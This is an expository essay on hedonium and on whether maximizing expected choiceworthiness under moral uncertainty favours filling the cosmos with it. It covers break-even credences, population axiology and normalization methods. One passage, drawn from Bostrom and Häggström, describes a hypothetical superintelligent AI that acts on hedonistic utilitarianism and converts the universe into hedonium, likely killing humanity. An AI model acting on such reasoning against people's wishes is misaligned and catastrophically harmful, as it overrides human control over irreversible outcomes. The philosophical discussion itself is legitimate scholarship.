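# Expected choiceworthiness and the case for hedonium under moral uncertainty

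## Hedonium, moral uncertainty and the rule of expected choiceworthiness

Hedonium is matter and energy arranged to produce the most pleasurable experience per unit of resources. It is hypothetical, and nobody knows how to make it. It interests philosophers because some moral theories imply that a universe full of hedonium would be the best possible universe, whereas most people find the prospect bleak or baffling. Someone who shares that reaction but is not quite sure of it would face a practical problem if humans or their machines ever gained the power to rearrange galaxies. That person is morally uncertain, and the best-known proposal for acting under such uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness.

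### Where the idea comes from

According to *Hedonium*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, the researcher Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman asked whether computing hardware optimized for pleasure would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as hardware optimized for pain, which Shulman called "dolorium", would produce units of pain. Shulman expected that it would.

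In a reply to the essay, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure is. One candidate is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice, but a machine that produced vast numbers of such differences might not seem to anyone to feel more than a human does. The objection applies to the definition of hedonium, because "most pleasure per unit of resources" makes sense only if pleasure comes in amounts that add up. Knutsson also points out that the best hardware by this standard would have the largest total pleasure, not necessarily the most intense, so hardware that produced a great deal of mild contentment might qualify.

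The idea of hedonium predates the word. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, were arguing about "orgasmium" in January 2011, and the site's current entry treats the two words as synonyms for a uniform substance with limited consciousness and constant bliss.

Nick Bostrom gave a fuller description in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure. The AI first makes "computronium", matter organized to compute as efficiently as possible, and then uses it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same resources, it leaves out whatever the pleasure does not need. It might remove memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (the capacity to plan and control one's actions), leaving only reward circuitry. It might also simulate minds coarsely, look up the results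 of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery. The result would hardly be a person, and whether it would feel anything is a separate question.

"Utilitronium" is a near-synonym of "hedonium" with a wider meaning. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines it as fairly uniform matter optimized for whatever the optimizer values. For a machine that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips, so it need not be conscious. Hedonium is the special case in which the optimizer values pleasure. The entry adds that no uniform arrangement of matter would be best for more complex values, and this is much of what divides supporters of hedonium from its critics. If pleasure is all that matters, then once someone has found the most efficient way to make it, there is no reason to make anything else.

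Few people find the idea of hedonium appealing. David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, suggests one reason. Intuitively, a person whose matter became utilitronium would not be there to enjoy it, whereas someone whose ordinary level of happiness rose sharply would keep most of their memories and values. That explains why people would not want to *become* hedonium, but it does not show that it would be bad for hedonium to exist. Showing that requires a view about what is good for the beings who live in the universe.

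### Three accounts of what is good for someone

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is good for someone in itself, unlike things such as money, which are good only for what they bring. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) notes that the usual division of theories of well-being into three families goes back to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses "pleasure" broadly, to include contentment, relief and joy as well as bodily sensation. On this view, friendship and knowledge count for the pleasure they contain or cause. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures chiefly by their duration and intensity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests that measure with a thought experiment. A soul waiting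 to be born can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has some faint pleasure and lasts as long as the soul likes. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life is the better choice if it is long enough. Many people refuse it at any length, though some accept it. Hedonium is as simple as the oyster but its pleasure isn't faint, so a follower of Bentham should find it easier to accept. John Stuart Mill's version of hedonism supports hedonium less, because Mill thought some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, were by their nature more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure.

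A view about what is good for one person implies nothing about what to do with galaxies unless we add that the pleasures and pains of all beings go into a single sum. From here on, "hedonism" means both claims together. If both are true and hedonium works, the case for making as much of it as possible is very short.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Much of the appeal of this view comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user any experience, such as that of writing a great novel. A user who wanted to write a novel would feel as if they were doing so, but their desire would be unfulfilled. A desire theorist could rate hedonium low because Bostrom's stripped-down minds would have few desires to fulfil, and because a cosmos of hedonium would rule out many things that people now alive want for themselves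 and for those who come after them. But some philosophers define pleasure as experience that its subject wants to continue, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, hedonism and desire theories are hard to tell apart. On a version that simply totals up satisfied desires, a mind that constantly wants its bliss to continue, and always gets its wish, might score very well. Parfit attacked the totalling version by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving each morning, which the addict can always satisfy easily. Taking the drug would add satisfied desires, but that is no reason to start. Desire theorists who answer by giving priority to desires about the shape of a whole life have little reason to favour hedonium, which has no such desires.

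Objective-list theorists think that several things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not simply because they are pleasant or wanted. A view is pluralist if it holds that things other than pleasure have final value, and most pluralists also count pleasure. Theron Pummer (2017) stresses that these pluralists disagree with hedonists about whether pleasure is the *only* such good. So a typical pluralist thinks hedonium would have some value, because it would contain an enormous quantity of one good. But it would contain none of the others, so the pluralist rates it low compared with the civilizations that the same matter and energy could have supported.

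None of this refutes hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing it after only a brief appeal to the experience machine. Hedonists can reply that people who pursue pleasure directly tend to miss it, so believing that novels and friends matter for their own sake may be useful even if the belief is false. Someone who finds this reply unconvincing can still admit that it might be right.

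### Moral uncertainty

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in hedonism is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Moral uncertainty is having credence in more than one moral theory, and it differs from uncertainty about ordinary facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who has £20 and could either eat out or pay for bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she does not know how much she owes to strangers far away.

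MacAskill and colleagues think that nearly everyone ought to be in Alice's position on contested moral questions. Ethics is difficult, and thoughtful, well-read people disagree about it. People are also overconfident: in psychological studies, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies used questions whose answers a researcher can look up, unlike moral questions, so applying the result to ethics is an inference. It seems reasonable, because it would be odd if people were better calibrated about ethics than about other subjects.

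### The rule

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here A is the option, T₁ to Tₙ are the theories, C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to it. The rule is to choose an option with the highest total.

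In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Calvin Baker (2024) imagines someone who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying. Her illustrative credences are 1/3 in Kantian ethics, on which lying violates a basic moral law, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that yields the most well-being.

| | Kantian ethics (credence 1/3) | Utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
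|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The last column comes from (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4 and (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. She should tell the truth, even though she thinks lying is twice as likely to be right as wrong.

The reason is that the stakes, meaning the size of the difference between the two options, are 110 on the Kantian theory and 1 on the utilitarian theory. If p is her credence in Kantian ethics, the two options tie when 110p = 1 − p, which makes p equal to 1/111. She would have to be more than 99% sure of utilitarianism before the rule favoured the lie. Baker regards this as a serious liability, because a theory with high enough stakes could determine what someone should do even if they had only a tiny credence in it.

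### Why anyone should follow it

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard advice when the facts are uncertain is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability, and MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, see no good reason to change the method when the uncertainty is moral. Nobody proposes separate decision theories for uncertainty about biology and uncertainty about history.

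MacAskill and Ord use the digits of π to answer the objection that talk of hedonism's chances makes no sense because moral truths are necessary, so if hedonism is true, it could not have been false. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if so.

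Their other case concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt had to be treated differently, Sophie might need to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd.

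Some philosophers reject the search for a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes "externalists" who think that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever they believe about morality. One of them, Brian Weatherson, argues that hedging between theories shows a fetish for doing the right thing as such, rather than concern for the people and animals affected. The usual reply is that nobody has direct access to the true principles and everybody has to act anyway. That seems enough to justify having some rule, but it gives less support to maximizing expected choiceworthiness in particular. MacAskill and Ord are open to a more risk-averse version of the rule if risk aversion turns out to be the right way to handle uncertainty about facts. Van de Poel's *Acceptable risk under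 moral uncertainty* (2025) nonetheless describes maximizing expected choiceworthiness as a popular procedure.

### Free units and free zeros

The numbers in the table present a difficulty because many theories that deal in amounts of value fix only the ratios between differences in value, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do for temperature. The step from 10°C to 20°C is twice the step from 20°C to 25°C, and it is still twice as big in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9), even though the two scales have different zeros and degree sizes. In the same way, if a function CW represents such a theory, then so does k × CW + c for any positive k and any c, where k sets the unit and c sets the zero. MacAskill and colleagues call a scale with this property an interval scale.

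Moving the zero point of the utilitarian scale doesn't change the rule's verdict. If we add 500 to both utilitarian entries in the table, both totals rise by the same amount, so truth-telling keeps its lead of 36. But changing the unit can change the verdict. Suppose we multiply the utilitarian entries by 1,000, so that truth-telling scores 1,000 and lying 2,000. The new numbers represent utilitarianism equally well, since lying is still better and every ratio of differences is the same. But truth-telling now has an expected choiceworthiness of 670 and lying has 1,300, so lying comes out ahead, as it would with any multiplier above 55.

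So the rule gives no answer until we specify how one theory's units compare in size with another's. MacAskill and Ord accept this and defend the rule only for cases where such comparisons are possible. In the truth-or-lie case, most readers make the comparison without noticing, because a grave wrong on one theory plainly seems to outweigh a small loss of comfort on the other. It is much less obvious how to compare hedonism with its rivals.

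### From a dinner party to the cosmos

MacAskill and Ord give another example close to this subject. Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but gives some credence to an objective list theory of wellbeing. An experience machine would make his life slightly more pleasant but deprive him of all real friendship and achievement. They think he should stay out, even if hedonism is true, because he would be risking a great deal for a small gain.

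Hedonium reverses Charlie's situation, because the person deciding doubts hedonism, and the stakes look enormous according to hedonism. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, discusses a scenario from Bostrom's book in which a superintelligent AI acts on hedonistic utilitarianism and converts the whole accessible universe into hedonium. Humans would probably all die, since running human brains is not the most efficient way to make pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and give up the other hundred billion galaxies to hedonium. He thinks this is consistent with placing great weight on morality, but Häggström doubts it. The preserved galaxy might hold 10²⁴ flourishing beings in place of the 10⁴⁵ even happier ones that hedonium would have allowed, and if hedonism is true, that loss dwarfs every wrong ever committed on Earth. Häggström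 admits that he still shares Bostrom's preference.

That argument assumes that hedonism is true, but most people would put their credence in it well below one half. Under the rule of expected choiceworthiness, they can't dismiss the argument for that reason, because a low credence multiplied by a large enough difference in value can still outweigh everything else. This raises the question of whether a theory that someone thinks is probably false can settle what happens to the cosmos.

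## The case that high stakes outweigh low credence in hedonism

The argument that high stakes outweigh low credence in hedonism is that the two possible mistakes differ in size. If hedonism is false, filling a galaxy with hedonium is a waste, but on many rival theories it is a much smaller waste than forgoing hedonium would be if hedonism is true.

### One block of resources

Suppose someone can turn all the matter and energy of a distant, lifeless solar system into one of three things: ordinary contented lives, a varied and flourishing civilization with science, friendship and art, or hedonium. The table gives the value of each on three moral theories. The numbers are illustrative and assume that hedonium would feel as good as its makers intend, which is open to doubt.

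| | Ordinary contented lives | Varied flourishing civilization | Hedonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Linear pluralist view | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Bounded rival | 1 | 10 | 0 |

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used, so twice the resources can produce twice the value. On a bounded view, value cannot pass some fixed limit, however many resources are used. The difference is enormous at cosmic scale. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, estimates that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value on a linear view, but might achieve nearly all of it on a bounded view with a low limit.

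A pluralist who scores hedonium at 1 must hold that pleasure is worth little without the other goods. Forethought describes one such view, which treats value as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one factor greatly reduces the total. A pluralist who simply added pleasure to the other goods, at the same rate as the hedonist, would also give hedonium about 10,000 and want it made. Credence in this simpler, additive pluralism therefore counts in favour of hedonium.

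All three theories give ordinary contented lives a value of 1. For now this is an assumption, and a different shared unit would change the results. Krister Bykvist offers some support for it in *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, where he points out that people who are unsure only about the right theory of well-being still have a single notion of value in mind, goodness for individuals, even though they don't know what is good for individuals. That fits a person undecided between hedonism and pluralism fairly well. It fits the bounded rival less well, because the dispute there is also about how value adds up.

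### The break-even credence

On all three theories, the civilization is better than ordinary lives, so the choice is between the civilization and hedonium. The stakes of that choice are 9,990 on hedonism, 999 on the linear pluralist view and 10 on the bounded rival.

Let p be the person's credence in hedonism, and suppose that the rest of her credence, 1 − p, goes to one rival. Choosing hedonium over the civilization has an expected gain of p × (hedonist stakes) and an expected loss of (1 − p) × (rival stakes). The two are equal when

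p = rival stakes / (rival stakes + hedonist stakes)

The break-even credence against the linear pluralist view is 999 / (999 + 9,990), which is 1/11 or about 9.1%. It falls to 10 / (10 + 9,990), or 0.1%, against the bounded rival.

Someone with a 5% credence in hedonism could divide the rest of her credence in different ways. If the other 95% goes to the linear pluralist view, the civilization has an expected choiceworthiness of 950.5 and hedonium has 500.95, so she should choose the civilization. If it goes to the bounded rival instead, the civilization has 10 and hedonium has 500, so she should make hedonium even though she is 95% sure that it would be worthless.

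Most people would spread their credence over more than two theories. If h, l and b are the credences in hedonism, the linear pluralist view and the bounded rival, hedonium wins whenever 9,990h is greater than 999l + 10b. At h = 5%, l = 20% and b = 75%, the left side is 499.5 and the right side is 207.3, so hedonium wins. If 40 points of credence move from the bounded rival to the linear pluralist view, the right side rises to 602.9 and the civilization wins. The bounded rival barely affects the result even when it has most of the credence, so hedonium wins roughly when the credence in hedonism is more than about a tenth of the credence in the linear pluralist view.

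Pearce guesses that most people would shrug if asked whether they would mind an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon becoming utilitronium. That reaction may not show that ordinary people's stakes are small too, because the question compares utilitronium with bare rock. The linear pluralist's 999 comes from the civilization that the same resources could have supported, which someone who shrugs about the rock may not have considered.

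### Why the total view overpowers its rivals

The stakes in the example are stipulated. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, show that when a decision affects enough people, one family of theories ends up with by far the highest stakes whatever numbers one starts from. A population axiology is a theory of how good outcomes are when they may contain different people, or different numbers of people. Write |X| for the number of people in a population X and X̄ for their average well-being. The theories they compare first are these:

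| Theory | Value of population X |
|---|---|
| Total view | X̄ × \|X\|, the sum of everyone's well-being |
| Average view | X̄ |
| Variable value views | X̄ × g(\|X\|), where g rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling (one version also flattens X̄) |
| Presentism | The total well-being of those in X who exist at the time of the choice |
| Necessitarianism | The total well-being of those in X who will exist whichever option one takes |

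On the total view, adding a person whose life is worth living but below average improves a population by an amount equal to that person's well-being, however many people there already are. On the average view, the addition makes things worse because it lowers the average, but only slightly if the population is large. Greaves and Ord let the original population grow without limit while its average and the new person's well-being stay fixed. In this "large-population limit", the loss on the average view shrinks towards zero, and so does whatever is at stake on the variable value views. On presentism and necessitarianism, nothing is at stake, because the new person does not exist yet and need not exist.

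In a large enough population, a small credence in the total view can outweigh a large credence in the average view. Suppose average well-being is 50, a newcomer's well-being would be 10, and someone has a credence of 1% in the total view and 99% in the average view. Adding the newcomer to n people gains 10 on the total view and loses 40/(n + 1) on the average view. If a unit counts equally on both views, the expected gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 39.6/(n + 1), so the gain is larger once n exceeds 395. If a unit on the average view counts a million times as much, the threshold rises to about 396 million people. A lower but nonzero credence in the total view, or a greater weight on the average view, raises the threshold but cannot remove it unless the weight itself changes with population size.

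Greaves and Ord say that a theory "overpowers" its rivals when its stakes are so high that it decides the outcome despite a low credence. Someone who is unsure between the total and average views should lean towards the total view precisely when the population is large. This result runs against a common intuition, which variable value views try to capture, that adding people with below-average welfare is good when the population is small and bad when it is large.

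The total view also outweighs its rivals in choices about the distant future, such as whether present people should take a small risk of human extinction to make themselves slightly better off. On the total view, the loss from taking that risk grows without limit as the possible future population grows. On the theories in the table that favour the risk, the benefit stays below a fixed ceiling because it depends on what happens to people alive now. By the break-even formula, the break-even credence therefore falls towards zero as the possible future population grows.

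Greaves and Ord test whether real populations are large enough for this to matter by comparing two theories, the total view and a "person-affecting" view on which merely possible future people do not count. They assume that both theories put the same value on helping someone who already exists. They also assume that humanity will last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century who each live for 100 years. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 future generations, that reduction in risk is worth a tenth of one generation's well-being, while the sacrifice is a thousandth. The stakes are therefore 99 times as high on the total view, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors the sacrifice if the credence in the total view is more than about 1% of the credence in the person-affecting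 view.

Their case about settling space is closer to the choice about hedonium, and its stakes are more lopsided. Present people accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century in order to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and lasts 200,000 years. This makes the stakes 100 million times as high on the total view.

### What carries over to hedonium

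The total view does not imply hedonism, because its supporters add up well-being but can disagree about what well-being is. A supporter who accepts an objective list would want to fill the planets with friendship and knowledge, and Greaves and Ord's result gives the hedonist no advantage over that person. But the mechanism behind the result does carry over: a theory whose stakes grow without limit outweighs any theory whose stakes are bounded.

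Suppose the running example has 1,000 blocks of resources and the bounded rival's limit is 10, which a single flourishing civilization already reaches. The hedonist stakes rise to 9,990,000 and the linear pluralist's to 999,000, while the bounded rival's stay at 10. The break-even credence against the linear pluralist view is still 9.1%, but against the bounded rival it falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Adding resources pushes the break-even credence toward zero against a bounded rival, but doesn't change it against a pluralist view whose stakes grow at the same rate as hedonism's.

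A rival theory can avoid being overpowered only if it makes hedonium worse than the alternative by an amount that grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that many serious theories could do the equivalent in the cases they consider. Their clearest example of one that could is the "Reverse Total View", a joke theory on which the value of any outcome is minus its value on the total view. The one serious exception they discuss is the critical-level family, which includes the total view as a special case. On a critical-level theory, the value of a population is (X̄ − α) × |X|, so a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level α.

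Critical levels could matter a great deal for hedonium. If hedonium consists of an enormous number of very brief or very simple minds, each might have lifetime welfare below the critical level α, and adding more of it would then make the world worse. Forethought makes a similar point about happy but very short-lived beings in general. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several critical-level theories is equivalent to placing all of that credence in one theory whose critical level is their weighted average. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a theory with critical level α is equivalent to 50% in a theory with critical level α/5. So a hedonist who gives even a little credence to critical levels needs to know whether a planet of hedonium would be one vast mind or a trillion tiny ones, and anyone can say very little about what hedonium would be.

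The 0.1% figure also doesn't apply to some bounded views, because they behave like linear ones in practice. Forethought explains that this can happen when the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, anything humans do changes the total only slightly. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so value grows roughly in proportion to resources over the range that humans can influence. Once we set the value of ordinary lives at 1, we can group such a view with the linear pluralist's. The figure therefore applies only to views that put a fairly low limit on the difference *humans* can make. One problem with those views is that they can rank one option above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

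Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) gives a detailed example of a bounded rival. It argues that nearly all existing population axiologies favour "tiling the universe with hedonium" or with copies of another maximally efficient life. Suppose everyone in a world of varied, excellent lives were raised to the level of the best-off person, which is surely an improvement. The new world would have the same levels of well-being as one in which everyone is a copy of that person. If only levels of well-being matter, the world of copies is just as good as the improved world and therefore better than the original.

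To avoid this conclusion, the saturation view gives each additional near-copy of an experience less value than the last. A toy version has nine kinds of experience, arranged in a grid. An experience adds value to its own cell and usually to the neighbouring ones, and each cell can approach a value of 1 but never reach it. A varied world can therefore approach a total value of 9, while a world with only one kind of experience can never exceed 6.

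The saturation view's limit on value keeps it from favoring gambles on tiny chances of vast value, but it also means that hedonism can outweigh the view under moral uncertainty. In the toy version, the difference in value between a varied world and a uniform one can never exceed 9, however many galaxies are involved, whereas under hedonism the difference grows with the number of galaxies. Someone who was almost certain of the saturation view, but had a small credence in hedonism and treated the two theories' units as equal, would therefore fill the universe with hedonium.

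This suggests that expected choiceworthiness may give the least weight to the pluralists who most dislike hedonium. If they object to its monotony, they care about variety, and there may be only so many kinds of worthwhile experience. Their stakes would then level off as the scale grows. A pluralist who thinks the billionth friendship is worth as much as the first has stakes that keep growing, so this view can counterbalance hedonism at any scale.

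Greaves and Ord defend overpowering by comparing it to insurance. People insure their homes although the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%, and an honest inquirer should probably not have a credence below 1% in the total view and its relatives. A similar credence in hedonism doesn't look excessive. But their defence also relies on the fact that people don't find preventing extinction and settling space repugnant. At most, these goals conflict with mild preferences. A cosmos of hedonium conflicts with strong preferences, so the defence is weaker here.

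### How much better hedonium could be

Everything so far takes for granted that hedonism puts hedonium at 10,000. The argument is very sensitive to this number, particularly against the linear pluralist view:

| Value of hedonium on hedonism | Break-even credence against the linear pluralist view | Break-even credence against the bounded rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% | 1% |
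| 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

At 100, only a near-convinced hedonist should choose hedonium over the linear pluralist's civilization. At a million, almost anyone who takes hedonism seriously should.

The main argument for a large number is that value per unit of resources is probably "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all follow this pattern. Forethought argues that the value of the different ways an advanced civilization could use matter is likely to follow it too. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter must give the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. There are astronomically many possible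 arrangements, and if their value is fat-tailed, nearly all of them fall far short of the best.

Someone who doubts that hedonium would be extremely valuable can still assign it a high expected value. If they think it 90% likely that hedonium would be worth only 100 and 10% likely that it would be worth 100,000, its expected value is 10,090. The figure in the example therefore doesn't have to be anyone's best guess.

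The evidence from actual experiences is suggestive but thin. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy that love brought him, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Ten years is about 315 million seconds, so, taken literally, Dostoevsky valued each second of bliss as much as tens of millions of seconds of life. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade.

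Forethought also cites a survey reported in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023), which proposes that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recall their two most intense pleasures and say how many times more intense the top one was. They asked the same about pain. After they removed likely bots, 97 people remained. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If each step down from the top halves the intensity, six or seven steps cover a hundredfold range, and a typical life seems likely to contain that many. In simulations, a fat-tailed distribution of experiences also matched the answers about pleasure better than a bell curve did.

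The survey was a pilot, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that some respondents may have exaggerated or struggled with ratios. About a dozen rated their "second most" intense experience above their most intense one. Even if the result is right, it concerns how much human experiences vary in intensity, while the argument for hedonium depends on pleasure *per unit of resources*. An experience 100 times as intense as another is no more efficient if it also uses 100 times as much energy.

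*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) lists several ways in which artificial minds might get far more well-being from resources than humans do. Evolution gave humans boredom and tolerance, which wear pleasures down, and designers could leave these out. Evolution probably also made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could make pleasures as strong as those pains, and perhaps stronger than anything a human brain can produce. Digital minds might also need less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that would be a 120-fold improvement. Gains of this kind multiply, so four separate tenfold improvements would produce a 10,000-fold gain.

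Some of the gains on their list do not help the case for hedonium. Running a mind a thousand times faster gives it a thousand times as much experience per hour, but the cost of the hardware rises roughly in proportion, and more steeply near the limits of the technology. Cheap hardware and freedom from boredom would be just as useful to a flourishing digital civilization. In the example, though, if the civilization were worth 1,000 on hedonism instead of 10, the break-even credence against the linear pluralist view would rise only from 9.1% to 10%.

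Shulman and Bostrom observe that many goods on pluralists' objective lists can also take extreme forms. Digital minds might have intellectual and moral virtues beyond the human range, or more and deeper friendships that last far longer than human ones. The fat-tail argument applies to these goods too, since it concerns linear views in general, not only hedonism. If the best use of resources is 100 times better than the example assumes on both hedonism and the linear pluralist view, the break-even credence stays at 9.1%. To lower it, a supporter of hedonium needs a reason to think that pleasure has a longer tail than knowledge or friendship. One possible reason is that pleasure is simpler, so more machinery can be stripped away, though this is a guess.

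The resources needed to create an experience might also rise faster than its intensity. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers robots that spread through space and convert planets into hedonium. He assumes that creating experiences has a convex cost, meaning that each further improvement takes more resources than the one before. Under that assumption, the robots would produce more total welfare by creating a mix of mediocre experiences than by perfecting every planet.

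To see why, suppose that an experience of intensity x requires 1 + x² units of resources, where the 1 is needed to have a mind at all. An experience of intensity 10 requires 101 units and yields about 0.1 units of pleasure per unit of resources. One of intensity 1 requires 2 units and yields 0.5, so the same resources produce about five times as much pleasure when spread over many mild experiences. Making the experiences even milder does not help. At an intensity of 0.1, the yield falls back to about 0.1 because almost all the resources go to having minds at all.

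If each increase in the intensity of pleasure took more resources than the last, hedonium would still be an option, but it would be the mildly contented kind that Knutsson had in mind, and Russell's ecstasies would be poor evidence about its value. Its advantage over ordinary contented lives would have to come mostly from efficient hardware and low overhead, and the figure of 10,000 would be harder to justify.

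Trammell adds a qualification that restores part of the advantage. If the robots have only a finite time, spreading further brings diminishing returns, and it generally becomes worthwhile to bring each planet closer to its best possible state. The accelerating expansion of the universe may impose such a limit by putting distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The robots would then have to get more pleasure out of the matter they already had, even as this took increasing effort.

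## The case for giving every theory an equal say

The case for hedonium depends on one very large number, and that number is large only because we assumed that ordinary contented lives are worth 1 on all three theories. Some philosophers don't want the choice to depend on an assumption like that. They think that if someone has equal credence in two theories, both should have equal influence over what she does, whatever numbers represent their values. MacAskill and colleagues call this the principle of "equal say" and recommend it for theories that have no common unit of value.

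The total and average views of population show why it matters where we set two theories' stakes equal. If we assume that the two views have the same amount at stake in a world with only one person, the total view decides almost every real choice about population. If we set their stakes equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view does. If nothing in either theory fixes the point at which their stakes match, choosing that point in effect decides which theory prevails.

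Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, add a case about lying. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts the rest of her credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both views, she should not lie even to save billions of people. They call this conclusion perverse. Few people's credence in hedonism is as low as one in a million, but hedonium can come out as the best option in the same way, because the stakes are so large on one theory.

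### Range and variance normalization

To normalize theories is to rescale them by a fixed statistical rule so that we can add their values. Ted Lockhart proposed one such rule in 2000, under the name "principle of equity among moral theories". It treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalization, and it gives an option A the score

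R(A) = (CW(A) − CW(worst)) / (CW(best) − CW(worst))

so that every theory's scores run from 0 to 1. Lockhart compared it to a fair election, where each ballot counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that the rule is arbitrary. One could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average option.

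Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalization, which equalizes how widely each theory's values spread:

Z(A) = (CW(A) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average value the theory assigns to the options. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from μ. With either rule, one then maximizes expected choiceworthiness using the new scores. A theory that ranks all options equally has no spread to divide by, so both rules leave its scores unchanged. This does no harm, since such a theory favours no option.

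Part of the argument for variance normalization is that range normalization depends only on a theory's best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone with 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying and 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If we match the two ranges over all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million. Absolutism has this much influence because it places almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale. This gives it a large variance for its range, so variance normalization gives it less weight than range normalization does.

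Equalizing the gap between the best option and the average, as in Sepielli's example, has a different fault. If one theory rates most options as fine and a few as terrible, and a second is its mirror image, with most options poor and a few wonderful, the two should surely have the same influence. They do under variance normalization, but this rule gives far more influence to the theory with the few terrible options.

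A geometric argument also supports giving every theory the same variance. With two options, we can plot any theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to them. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the decision. A natural measure of a theory's influence is its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. The same holds with more options, so theories have equal influence when their variances are equal.

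Another argument for variance normalization uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how someone's credence is divided among theories, and we raise her credence in one theory very slightly. Her decisions will then improve slightly by that theory's standards. Variance normalization makes the expected improvement the same for every theory.

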